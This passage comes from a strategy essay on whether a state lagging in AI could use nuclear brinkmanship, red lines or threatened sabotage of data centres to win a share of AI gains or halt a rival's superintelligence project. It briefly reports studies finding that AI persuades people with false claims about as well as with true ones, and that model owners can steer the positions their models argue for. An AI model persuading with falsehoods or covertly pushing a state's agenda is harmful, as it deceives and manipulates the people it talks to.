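A leader might also use its AI systems to persuade people in the laggard that their country's arsenal was dangerous or that the leader's terms were fair. If enough people were convinced, the laggard might drop its demands without any pressure from abroad.

There is now good evidence that AI can change individual people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

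The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. The best performers could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and did paid research on them in advance. AI still moved opinions more than they did, by about 13 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

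Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage mainly to volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

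In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. One petition topic was nuclear disarmament, which is close to what a leader might want a laggard's public to support.

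Swaying a rival state's politics would still be much harder than persuading someone in a conversation. AI's effect was measured on a scale of agreement, not in votes, and it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. By then, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The petition study also found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A campaign that made people in the laggard think better of the leader might therefore not get them to act differently.

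The leader would also need people's attention. A single 14-minute conversation with each of 100 million adults would take about 23 million hours of their time, and the leader would have to repeat the conversations as the effects wore off. The participants in the experiments were paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people's exposure to a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. A government that controls its country's networks could block foreign chat services and run its own campaign, and it might not need the best AI to do so. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a 2025 study with nearly 77,000 British participants showed that small, widely available models can be trained to persuade as well as very large ones.

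Public opinion also matters less where a few officials control the arsenal. None of the experiments tested whether AI could persuade experienced officials who had advisers and classified information and expected foreign manipulation.

The leader's chances would be better if people in the laggard used the leader's AI every day. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, some of them about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that control the models can decide which positions the models argue for. This is a problem for a laggard that demands access as its share of AI gains. If the leader agreed but ran the models on its own computers, the laggard would be letting AI that the leader controls into its schools and ministries. A service that kept working but slowly changed its advice might be more dangerous to a government than the sudden cut-off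 that President Putin fears.

A nuclear threat is a poor answer to this kind of persuasion. No single conversation does enough harm to justify one. The laggard's government would have to show that the leader had arranged the persuasion and that it had changed a political outcome, and its own citizens might reply that they had simply changed their minds. If the government's officials were persuaded too, they would no longer want to carry out the threat.

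### Small steps and subnuclear dominance

Strategists use the term salami tactics for taking something in slices, each too thin to provoke a serious response. Schelling compared it to a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and it is never clear that he has disobeyed.

The invented scale from the argument about refused payments shows why small steps work against a nuclear power. On that scale, the laggard has 80 points as things stand, 10 under occupation and 0 after a nuclear exchange. Suppose the leader takes one point at a time, perhaps by sending drones slightly closer to the laggard's coast, then buying a port in a neighbouring country, then interfering with a satellite. After the first step the laggard has 79 points, all of which it would lose by launching. After seventy steps it has 10, the same as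 under occupation, but no step took more than one point. An invasion would have taken all 70 points at once, which is much more likely to provoke a launch.

A laggard could see where the steps were heading and threaten to launch at the first one. But it can't be sure that the leader will take the other sixty-nine, and after each step it would still lose more by going to war than by waiting. The leader can't know exactly when the laggard would become angry enough to launch anyway, so it has some reason to stop well short of 10.

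Ordinary countries answer small steps with small steps of their own, such as expelling diplomats, imposing tariffs or sending ships. A laggard would have fewer such options if the leader had "subnuclear dominance". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses this term for a military advantage so large that a state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact. Its examples include advanced drones, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. The paper contrasts this with a "strategic monopoly", in which the leader can also defeat a rival's nuclear arsenal, perhaps by locating every submarine or intercepting every missile.

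Under subnuclear dominance, the laggard would still have working missiles but would lose almost any contest below the nuclear level. If a drone flew over its coast, it could only do nothing or threaten a response far out of proportion. This makes each small step safer for the leader.

The subnuclear weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues list are not nuclear and would leave the laggard's nuclear arsenal intact, but using them could still provoke a nuclear response. An attack that destroyed a country's power grid and water supply would kill many people within days, and Medvedev listed a massive non-nuclear attack in his article among the possible causes of a Russian nuclear strike. A careful leader would gain more by holding such a weapon in reserve to discourage the laggard from resisting the small steps.

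The laggard may also have ways to retaliate without using its missiles. Sabotaging data centres and power lines is easier than building them, and the proposed regime of mutual assured AI malfunction depends on that. A laggard that could respond to one small step by damaging one data centre would be in a stronger position than one whose only serious weapon was its missiles.

### Red lines declared in advance

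A laggard could try to supply the missing trigger itself by announcing that it would treat a denial of trade, a seizure of resources in space or interference in its politics as an act of aggression, and that it might respond with nuclear weapons. The announcement would give both sides a point to watch for in a gradual process. It would also mean that backing down would damage the government's reputation. The leading state would have to judge whether the laggard meant it.

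A red line against denying trade is a demand for access, though it sounds like deterrence. To respect it, the leader would have to keep selling chips or AI services every year. It is as hard to enforce as any other demand for access, and the laggard would also have to explain why it had tolerated existing export controls.

The oil embargo that helped drive Japan to war in 1941 cut off something its navy and economy needed immediately, but the laggard in the worked example loses nothing it has and keeps growing throughout. A country's threat to answer a blockade of food or fuel with nuclear weapons would be fairly believable, because the blockade could bring the country down within months. It is much harder to believe that a government would accept destruction because it could not buy the best AI.

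A limit on claiming resources in space would be easier to define. Rockets and large structures in orbit are visible, and the leader could comply by not building them, which makes this a properly deterrent demand. The laggard could also appeal to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as national territory. Governments disagree about whether the treaty also covers materials extracted there. However, the first factory on the Moon would look like a research project, and later ones might too. If the laggard set the limit at a fixed share of the resources, the leader could take everything up to that share.

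The laggard would also be threatening to destroy itself over sunlight it had never used. The leader might prefer to settle, because it could do so by giving up very little. A thousandth of one percent of the Sun's output is more than ten thousand times the energy that reaches Earth. However, the laggard would need some reason to believe that the leader would not later take that share back.

Political interference is the hardest area in which to set a credible red line. Governments constantly accuse each other of it, and they define it differently. A laggard that promised nuclear retaliation for foreign propaganda would face an apparent violation within weeks. When it did nothing, the leader would learn that the threat was empty and might doubt the laggard's other red lines. A government that wants its red lines taken seriously therefore has good reason to declare very few.

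The believable red lines are those against sudden, violent losses. A laggard could say in advance that it would treat a cyberattack on its power grid, or an attempt to disable its submarines, like an armed attack. Many people would already be dying, or the country would be about to lose its only protection, so the leader could not safely assume that the laggard would do nothing. Even these threats carry a risk of error, because investigators may need weeks to identify who carried out a cyberattack and a frightened government might not wait. But a leader could respect all of these lines and still outgrow the laggard just by keeping its best technology at home and letting its economy grow.

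## The view that shared nuclear risk gives a weak state bargaining power

A government is unlikely to destroy its own country over AI income, but it might accept a small chance of destruction. The laggard could therefore press its demand through brinkmanship. It could send its submarines to sea, move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and fly bombers towards the leader's coast, and announce that this would continue until the leader agreed to give it a share.

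Schelling (1980) called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* illustrates the idea with two people at the edge of a cliff who would fall together. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe him. But if he starts leaping up and down and shuffling his feet, a gust of wind might kill them both, even though he still doesn't want to die.

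### A contest over risk

Even when the leader and the laggard can each destroy the other, one may have more bargaining power. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, explains that two governments facing the same danger can differ in how much risk they will accept, and the one that will accept more can wait for the other to give in. Neither has to be reckless; each may dread every step but take it because backing down seems worse.

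Powell thinks that such a contest can occur between the United States and a much smaller nuclear power if two conditions hold. Both governments must prefer backing down to fighting a nuclear war, and their actions must be able to raise the chance of a war that neither has ordered. The first condition is easy to accept. Powell cites a calculation by Steve Fetter that a single 20-kiloton bomb on a sparsely populated city without civil defence would kill 40,000 people, and few regional disputes are worth that many deaths to the United States. He also finds little evidence that the rulers of small nuclear states would rather suffer American retaliation than back down.

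The second condition is more doubtful. Scott Sagan and others argue that new nuclear states will have more trouble controlling their weapons than the superpowers had. Kenneth Waltz saw no reason to expect this, because those states have every incentive to be careful. A laggard with perfect control over its forces could not use the risk of an accident as a threat. According to RJISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, brinkmanship theory assumes that inadvertent war is a strong possibility, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg questioned the history behind that assumption, including the common belief that statesmen lost control of events in July 1914.

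But Trachtenberg's own study of the Cuban missile crisis, which Powell quotes, found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without anyone deliberately choosing it. They accepted some risk and deliberately used it to influence Moscow. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into a model of the same crisis and concluded that it came very close to the brink of nuclear war. Their figures depend on the model, but a laggard can have bargaining power without proving that accidental war is likely, as long as the leader cannot rule it out.

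### Resolve against power

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, applied this theory to AI in an article for *Foreign Affairs* and then in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet on issues Russia cares about enough, it can always make a move that adds some risk of escalation or of a nuclear accident. This limits what the United States can make Russia do.

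Later in the interview, Winter-Levy doubts that a country would automatically gain political dominance if AI gave it unchallenged technological superiority. The United States had an enormous technological lead in Vietnam and against the Taliban and lost both wars. It also had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did, but did not use that advantage to impose its will, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive attack. Asked about economic pressure, propaganda and cyber operations, Winter-Levy accepts that new kinds of competition might get around nuclear weapons, as peaceful outgrowing would. But he calls the record of such tools against nuclear-armed opponents "extremely mixed", and says even that is generous.

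In all of these cases the weaker side was holding on to something it already had, such as its territory or its government, whereas a laggard would be demanding income that belongs to the leader. Neither analyst claims that a state can use its arsenal to collect payments. Even officials who used the word blackmail usually did not mean demands for payment. Powell quotes Donald Rumsfeld's warning in 2001 that rogue states might hold Americans "hostage to nuclear blackmail", which Rumsfeld described as a way to keep the United States from intervening against aggression.

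Still, if resolve decides these contests, a laggard could win a dispute over money by caring more about receiving the share than the leader cares about keeping it. The laggard might care more because a sum that a rich country would hardly miss could transform a poor one.

### Deriving the critical risk

A little algebra gives the highest risk of war that each side would accept. Let *b* be the value that the laggard's government places on a future with the share, *a* the value of a future without it, and *w* the value of a nuclear war. Suppose the government holds out until the total risk of war has reached *r*, and the leader then gives in. Before the crisis begins, that plan is worth

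(1 − r)b + rw

Giving up at once is worth *a*. Holding out is at least as good if (1 − r)b + rw ≥ a, which rearranges to

r ≤ (b − a)/(b − w)

The right-hand side is the laggard's critical risk. The numerator is what the laggard would gain from the share, and the denominator is the difference in value to the laggard between having the share and having a war.

For the leader, let *A* be the value of keeping everything, *B* the value of conceding and *W* the value of war. By the same steps, it should hold out only if

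r ≤ (A − B)/(A − W)

Powell defines a state's resolve by the same ratio. Because each limit is a ratio, comparing them doesn't require converting the leader's points into the laggard's.

Suppose war is worth 0 to both sides. The leader gets 100 if it keeps everything and 95 if it concedes a share, so it would accept at most a 5 percent risk of war to avoid conceding. The laggard gets 100 with the share, and the risk it would accept to obtain it depends on how bad exclusion would be.

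| What exclusion means for the laggard | Its score if excluded | Its critical risk | The leader's critical risk | Who can hold out longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small disadvantage | 97 | 3% | 5% | Leader |
| A serious loss | 80 | 20% | 5% | Laggard |
| Subjugation | 20 | 80% | 5% | Laggard |

The middle row uses the same scores as the earlier argument against launching after a refusal. That argument still holds, because a deliberate launch carries a 100 percent risk of war, which exceeds every limit in the table. But a laggard that would never launch on purpose might accept a risk of up to 20 percent, while the leader would accept no more than 5 percent.

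If both governments knew these numbers, they would not have a crisis. Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which winners and losers both pay. The two sides bid by accepting risk, and both are exposed to the danger until one drops out. A government that knows the other will outbid it has no reason to bid. A laggard in the top row would therefore never make the demand. A leader facing a laggard in the middle row would concede at the start, so a weak state could in principle obtain a share without a crisis.

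Brinkmanship also lets the laggard impose a smaller penalty for small offences, such as a levy that arrives one-tenth short. If the full levy is worth 5 points to the leader, the missing tenth is worth only half a point, and the leader should not accept even a 1 percent risk of war to keep it. An alert that created that risk would be enough to deter the shortfall, if the laggard cared enough to order one.

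Nobody can measure such risks accurately. An alert that generals think carries a 1 percent risk of war might carry 4 percent or almost none. Small risks also add up. Twenty separate alerts at 1 percent each would bring an 18 percent chance of war, which is close to the highest risk the laggard in the middle row would accept to get the entire share.

### Why a modest demand is stronger

The leader's limit is low because it gives up little by conceding. If the laggard demands more, the leader has more reason to hold out, while the laggard may gain little from the extra amount. A poor country would probably spend the first part of its share on its most urgent needs, such as medicine and electricity, and the rest on things that matter less. The next table uses invented values to show what happens as the demand grows, with the laggard still at 80 if excluded.

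| Cost of the demand to the leader | The leader's critical risk | The laggard's score with the share | The laggard's critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1% | 97 | 18% |
| 5 points | 5% | 100 | 20% |
| 10 points | 10% | 101 | 21% |
| 30 points | 30% | 103 | 22% |

With these numbers, the laggard can hold out longer than the leader for any of the first three demands. Its limit is eighteen times the leader's for the first demand but only about twice the leader's for the third. For the largest demand, the leader can hold out longer.

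This matters for the choice between money, access and governance rights. A dollar paid costs the leader a full dollar, though a poorer country may value it more. Access can cost less. The leader could let the laggard's hospitals and schools use last year's model for the price of some chips and electricity, and it would give up little of its lead. It could lose far more by handing over a copy of its newest model's weights. A general vote on AI policy might be the largest concession of all, since the leader could not know in advance what it would lose. By this reasoning, the laggard could most easily extract access to a useful but slightly outdated model.

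The leader can use the same arithmetic. Suppose it offers the 1-point package before any crisis starts, which puts the laggard at 97 and the leader at 99. If the laggard then threatens a crisis to get the rest of the 5-point share, its limit is 3 percent. The leader's limit is (99 − 95)/99, or about 4 percent, so it can refuse. The laggard has gained 17 of the 20 points it wanted, and the leader has given up 1 point instead of 5. The laggard's arsenal may be part of the reason for the offer, but the leader chose the package, and the arithmetic doesn't give the laggard an open-ended claim on AI income.

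Fear of further demands makes the leader less willing to concede. If it expects one 5-point concession to lead to four more, whether to this laggard or to others, it stands to lose 25 points by giving in. Its limit then rises to 25 percent, above the laggard's limit in every row of the table. The assurance dilemma, in which a coercer that looks more dangerous also looks less trustworthy, therefore affects who can hold out longer. A laggard does better with a demand that the leader can satisfy once and publicly, and that other countries cannot easily copy.

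### When governments misjudge each other

All of these results assume that each side knows how much the other values the outcome. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) modeled threats as a simple game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then decides whether to punish. He pointed out that the payoffs are subjective and concluded that successful blackmail is an art that requires more than logic.

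Both sides would also have reason to mislead each other. A laggard at 97 would want the leader to think that exclusion would ruin the laggard, and a leader that could easily afford to pay would want to seem afraid of setting a precedent. Ellsberg listed ways for a threatener to be believed even though carrying out the threat would hurt it, including appearing irrational and making the victim unsure what would be rational. A sincere laggard might behave just as a bluffing one would.

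The laggard's government may not know its own score. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states know what nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows what it would be like to live in a world where another country had won the race to AGI, or whether that would be so bad. In the first table, the laggard's limit is 3 percent for a small disadvantage and 80 percent for subjugation, and two advisers to the same president could defend either number.

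Suppose the laggard is at 80 and believes that the leader will give in at 5 percent, but the leader's limit is 25 percent because it fears a string of later demands. When the risk passes 5 percent, the laggard assumes that the leader will concede at any moment, so it keeps going until the risk reaches 20 percent and then gives up. The two countries have run a one-in-five chance of nuclear war, and the laggard has gained nothing.

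Sensible governments would stop earlier, knowing that the other side might never yield. In one of Powell's illustrations, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. Powell chose these values as examples rather than estimating them from real crises, so the general pattern is more informative than the number. The danger is small when one side is clearly more determined and greatest when the two sides can't tell which is more determined.

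Demands for a share of AI gains would often fall in that dangerous middle, because exclusion from AI works too slowly to threaten a government's survival immediately. Powell argues that when the survival of a small state's government is at stake, the balance of resolve will usually clearly favour that government, so the stronger state will leave it alone. When survival is not immediately at stake, each side may believe it can outlast the other.

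Emotions may disrupt the calculation further. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that they can bring chance into nuclear bargaining in ways that contradict the rational theory. A humiliated leader might raise the risk when, according to the formula, it should pay. The laggard could respond to these problems by starting with the mildest alert it thinks might work. Dixit and colleagues observe that threats would have no obvious upper limit in size if they never failed and never went wrong by accident. Since they can do both, a careful strategist keeps them small.

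### What the leader can do in return

The leader can also put its forces on alert, but this helps it less than one might expect. Powell cites Barry Nalebuff's result that making a crisis dangerous more quickly does not change how much risk the two sides end up running, because they drop out sooner. Governments care about the level of danger, not how quickly it rose. If the leader will bear a 5 percent risk and the laggard 20 percent, the leader still reaches its limit first, even if it was the one that raised the risk.

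Ordinary pressure can help the leader more. Suppose the leader blocks the laggard's ports and disrupts its banks for as long as the alert lasts, costing the laggard 16 points. Holding out is then worth less, so the laggard's limit falls from 20 percent to (20 − 16)/100, or 4 percent, which is below the leader's. But the leader must be ready to lift the pressure as soon as the laggard stands down. If the laggard expected the damage to last even after it stood down, leaving it with 60 points, it would have more reason to take risks, and its limit would rise to 40 percent.

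The laggard can respond in kind. It may be able to damage data centres or undersea cables. A leader that lost 4 of its 5 points this way would hold out only until the risk reached 1 percent. But the richer country can usually bear such losses for longer, and the sabotage might start the war both sides are trying to avoid.

The leader can also make war less terrible for itself. Powell treats missile defence as reducing the damage from a nuclear attack, which makes its owner act as though it had more resolve. If defences raised the leader's score after a war from 0 to 50, its limit would double to 10 percent. To match the laggard's 20 percent, it would need a score of 75, which means it would lose only a quarter of what it had in a nuclear war. Powell likewise finds that defences change little until they are very good. Until they are almost perfect, improving them also raises the chance of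 a nuclear attack on the country they protect, because that country pushes harder and the balance of resolve becomes less clear.

A small arsenal has a similar weakness. If the laggard could destroy only a few cities, the leader might score well above 0 after a war. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over how much the number of cities at risk matters. Most academic specialists think that once some retaliation is certain, the number of surviving warheads matters little. American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that is right, Russia could press a demand more effectively than North Korea could, and AI would weaken both if it enabled the leader to destroy most of their missiles. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead could undermine mutual assured destruction altogether.

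### Raising the risk against a peaceful leader

The formula leaves out who started the crisis, but people would care a great deal about that. When Kennedy surrounded Cuba with warships, he could point to Soviet missiles on the island. A laggard that put its bombers in the air because another country was growing rich would have no comparable excuse, and most people would see it as the aggressor. Paying would then be even more humiliating for the leader, which would raise the leader's limit. A government that might have paid 5 points quietly could refuse to pay 1 point during an alert.

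A laggard could avoid some of this by waiting until the leader does something the laggard can plausibly call hostile, such as testing a system for tracking submarines. The laggard's alert would then look like a response. But the obvious demand would then be for the leader to stop the test, and a levy on AI income would look unrelated.

Another reply is that the laggard might not need to make a threat. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state which fears for its arsenal may drive its mobile launchers faster or send fewer signals that an enemy could intercept. Both steps protect its ability to retaliate but also make an accident more likely. The leader would share that danger even if the laggard had demanded nothing, and might be glad to pay to reduce it. The laggard would then be pointing to a problem that already affects both sides, much as Turkey did when it asked Europe for help with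 refugees.

This is probably the most persuasive form of the view, because the leader gets something in return for its money and need not feel that it has submitted to blackmail. It also limits what the laggard can expect. A leader worried about accidents would probably offer better warning systems, a direct line between commanders or a promise not to hunt submarines. It might add some AI access to secure an agreement. It has no obvious reason to offer a tenth of its income unless the laggard would otherwise keep its forces on hair-trigger alert, in which case the payment would again be a ransom.

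### Countries that share the danger but not the gains

The two formulas leave out countries that neither made nor received the demand, though a nuclear war over AI income could kill people there too. In *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) writes that when Russian forces faced a devastating loss around Kherson in autumn 2022, nuclear risk became more salient than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. A laggard's nuclear alert could spread the same fear to governments with no stake in the dispute.

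The laggard might hope that these governments would press the leader to pay. If the demand costs the leader only 5 percent of what it has, a frightened neighbour could reasonably call refusal selfish. But the same neighbour could see that the laggard had created the danger, and might join an embargo until the laggard withdrew its threat. A country that has fallen behind in AI needs its trading partners more than the leader does, so it has more to lose by angering them. Some other nuclear-armed states might also not want the tactic to succeed, unless they planned to use it themselves.

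Outside governments could help both sides by proposing a common fund that gave every country some access to advanced AI. The leader could concede more easily because contributing to the fund wouldn't look like giving in to a threat. The laggard would receive part of what it wanted, but on the same terms as countries with no missiles. The leader would have to decide whether helping all of them was worse for it than facing one laggard's nuclear alert.

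## The view that the threat must come early and demand a halt

A laggard might do better to make its threat before there is any AI income to divide. Some strategists think its real leverage is over whether anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A rival could damage the huge data centres needed to build such a system. Once finished, the system might help the leader find the laggard's submarines or intercept its missiles, which would make the laggard's threats much weaker.

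The idea predates the current AI race. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, cites a 2023 *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a plan assumes that outsiders can watch for some level of progress, and that stopping development there would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

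### Sabotage as a threat

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a version that does not need a treaty. They reason that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would threaten to disrupt its project before it got that far. The threatened actions range from covert interference with computers to physical sabotage to open attack. If every great power expects this, none can safely race ahead alone.

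In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics of this proposal. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. They also say that most laboratories have lax security and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A leader could fix these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the race.

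They stress that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. This makes the threat easier to believe than the one in the payment letter, because a laggard that wrecks a project it fears gains at least a delay, even if the leader never agrees to anything. In that respect, sabotage is closer to brute force than to coercion. The laggard also has less reason to fear destroying itself, because most of the threatened actions fall far short of nuclear war. Its nuclear arsenal would stay in the background, where it could deter the leader from answering sabotage with an invasion.

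But a threat should also make giving in more attractive than resisting. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a country loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop before the sabotage comes.

An example with invented numbers shows how serious the gap is. Suppose the leader scores 100 if it builds superintelligence alone and 60 if it never gets it, and sabotage has a 60 percent chance of ending the project. Continuing is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60, or 76, more than the 60 from stopping. Even if sabotage were certain to work, continuing would be worth 60, the same as stopping. If there is also a risk *r* that the contest ends in a nuclear war worth 0, continuing is worth 76(1 − r), which falls below 60 once the risk passes about 21 percent. Shared nuclear risk can therefore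 make stopping the better choice, which sabotage alone cannot, but only at a level of danger that most governments would find appalling.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the leader refuses to stop. The leader would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. It might choose less dangerous methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for the most dangerous ones. And if it ignored every warning, other countries would learn much more about its intentions. These benefits would matter to a frightened neighbour, but they amount to slowing the leader down and bring the laggard no income.

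### Do not start, or stop

A demand not to begin training a system counts as deterrence under Schelling's test. But AI companies are already training advanced models, so a laggard that wants all such work to end has to compel, which requires a deadline and visible submission by the target. MAIM shares this part of the difficulty whenever the rival notices the danger late.

Defenders would answer that the line should be set beyond current work. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting it at an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development rather than research in which AI assists people. A leader could respect that line by keeping human researchers in charge, and could carry on its existing business. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the complaint by Rehman and colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They see sabotage as self-defense against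 a coercive bid for total dominance.

The answer works best if the forbidden step is a distinct event, but it may not be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress are arguably visible already, because coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. If people do a little less of the work each month, a demand not to start can become a demand to stop without anyone noticing when.

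Even a compellent demand to halt has advantages over a yearly levy. Once the project has stopped, the leader complies by leaving it switched off, so the demand becomes a deterrent one. The leader can also disguise its submission more easily. Oscar Delaney, in his essay for IAPS, points out that the American government could say it had slowed down because of its own worries about safety, which might even be true. Hendrycks and Khoja note that people could lose control of a system that designs its own successors, which would endanger the leader's allies as well as its enemies. Countries that would condemn nuclear blackmail for money might therefore quietly hope that a demand to halt succeeded.

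### When to make the demand

The laggard must act before the project is beyond its reach, but it also has to be sure enough of the danger to run serious risks. These two conditions pull in opposite directions. Suppose the laggard scores 80 if the world stays much as it is, 20 if the leader comes to dominate it and 0 after a nuclear war. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that an undisturbed project ends in domination, and *q* the chance that its pressure would stop the project. Leaving the project alone is worth 80 − 60p. Pressure that does not lead to war adds 60pq. The laggard should accept a risk of war no higher than

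r = 60pq / (80 − 60p + 60pq)

| Stage of the leader's project | Chance of domination if left alone (*p*) | Chance that pressure still works (*q*) | Highest risk of war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | 10% | 90% | 7% |
| A clear and growing lead | 60% | 60% | 33% |
| Almost finished | 95% | 5% | 11% |

With these invented values the laggard is most dangerous in the middle. At the start it could easily stop the project but sees little reason to risk war. Near the end it is desperate, but a nuclear crisis would probably not save it. (A government that had stopped calculating might of course act anyway.)

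The middle stage may be short or hard to recognise. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, which British and American weather aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. An advance in AI leaves no such trace. The institute also notes that DeepSeek's cheap models surprised observers, as Sputnik had in 1957. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* goes further, predicting that governments will recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight.

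The case for an early threat also depends heavily on whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's attempts to do so. If he is right, a laggard with secure missiles can expect to keep its independence, *p* stays low, and its threats to stop the project are much weaker. The case for acting early is strongest for a country that expects its nuclear protection to expire. But Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fear of a first strike can make governments quick to shoot in a crisis, so a laggard might behave as though *p* were high when it was not.

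### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps and puts a rough probability on each. He assumes that the United States is the leader and China the rival. He says the same logic could apply to Russia, which may have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI.

The first step is that China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States builds superintelligence and nobody else has anything comparable. By this he means that the Communist Party loses power or China ceases to be a great power. He gives this step a probability of about 70 percent. A small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research, and Chinese intelligence services are good enough to follow American progress. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and they could be caught off guard if it did. Even if they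 had an accurate picture of a laboratory, they would not know from that how the laboratory's product would change the balance of power.

He gives about a 60 percent chance to the second step, that China acts on this fear. He counts it as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. Few governments would leave their survival to a rival's goodwill, and a promise made before the United States became dominant would be hard to enforce afterwards. China might still hold back because it feared escalation or expected to copy or steal whatever the Americans built. Physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects would also go far beyond current practice, although governments already tolerate a good deal of hacking.

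The last step, again put at about 60 percent, is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But Washington might see giving in as weak, move its projects to protected sites, or not believe Beijing, which has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

Since he estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, he can multiply them:

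0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each figure were 80 percent, the product would be about 51 percent, and if each were 50 percent, it would be about 13 percent. Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that this process slows AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly much longer. But he defines the second step so that a Chinese attack already causes a delay of that length, and he puts the chance of an attack at 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is better read as the chance of a delay that ends with the United States backing down.

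The steps in his estimate lead only to the rival gaining time, and he gives no probability that it would also gain money, AI systems or a vote. If, for illustration, half of the successful halts led to some share, the chance of getting one would be about one in eight. His figure is also hard to apply to other laggards, because China has a large economy, skilled hackers and its own AI industry. North Korea might be just as frightened, but it would be less able to impose a six-month delay.

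### The dispute over red lines

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what such a regime would need. Rivals must agree on, or at least announce, which activities would trigger sabotage, such as training a model with a certain level of hacking ability, and they must be able to monitor those activities. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere. It is hard to see who would keep security within that range, since a company that strengthens its defences against criminals will usually make life harder for foreign spies too.

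Delaney accepts that no clear line exists. Recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate, but it comes in degrees, and a leader could use salami tactics, adding a few more chips each time. But he gives two reasons why threats might still work. First, ambiguity can deter. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if intrusions went unpunished. Second, a rival can reveal its limits as it goes, starting with minor interference and watching the response. This leaves time to negotiate before anyone does something irreversible.

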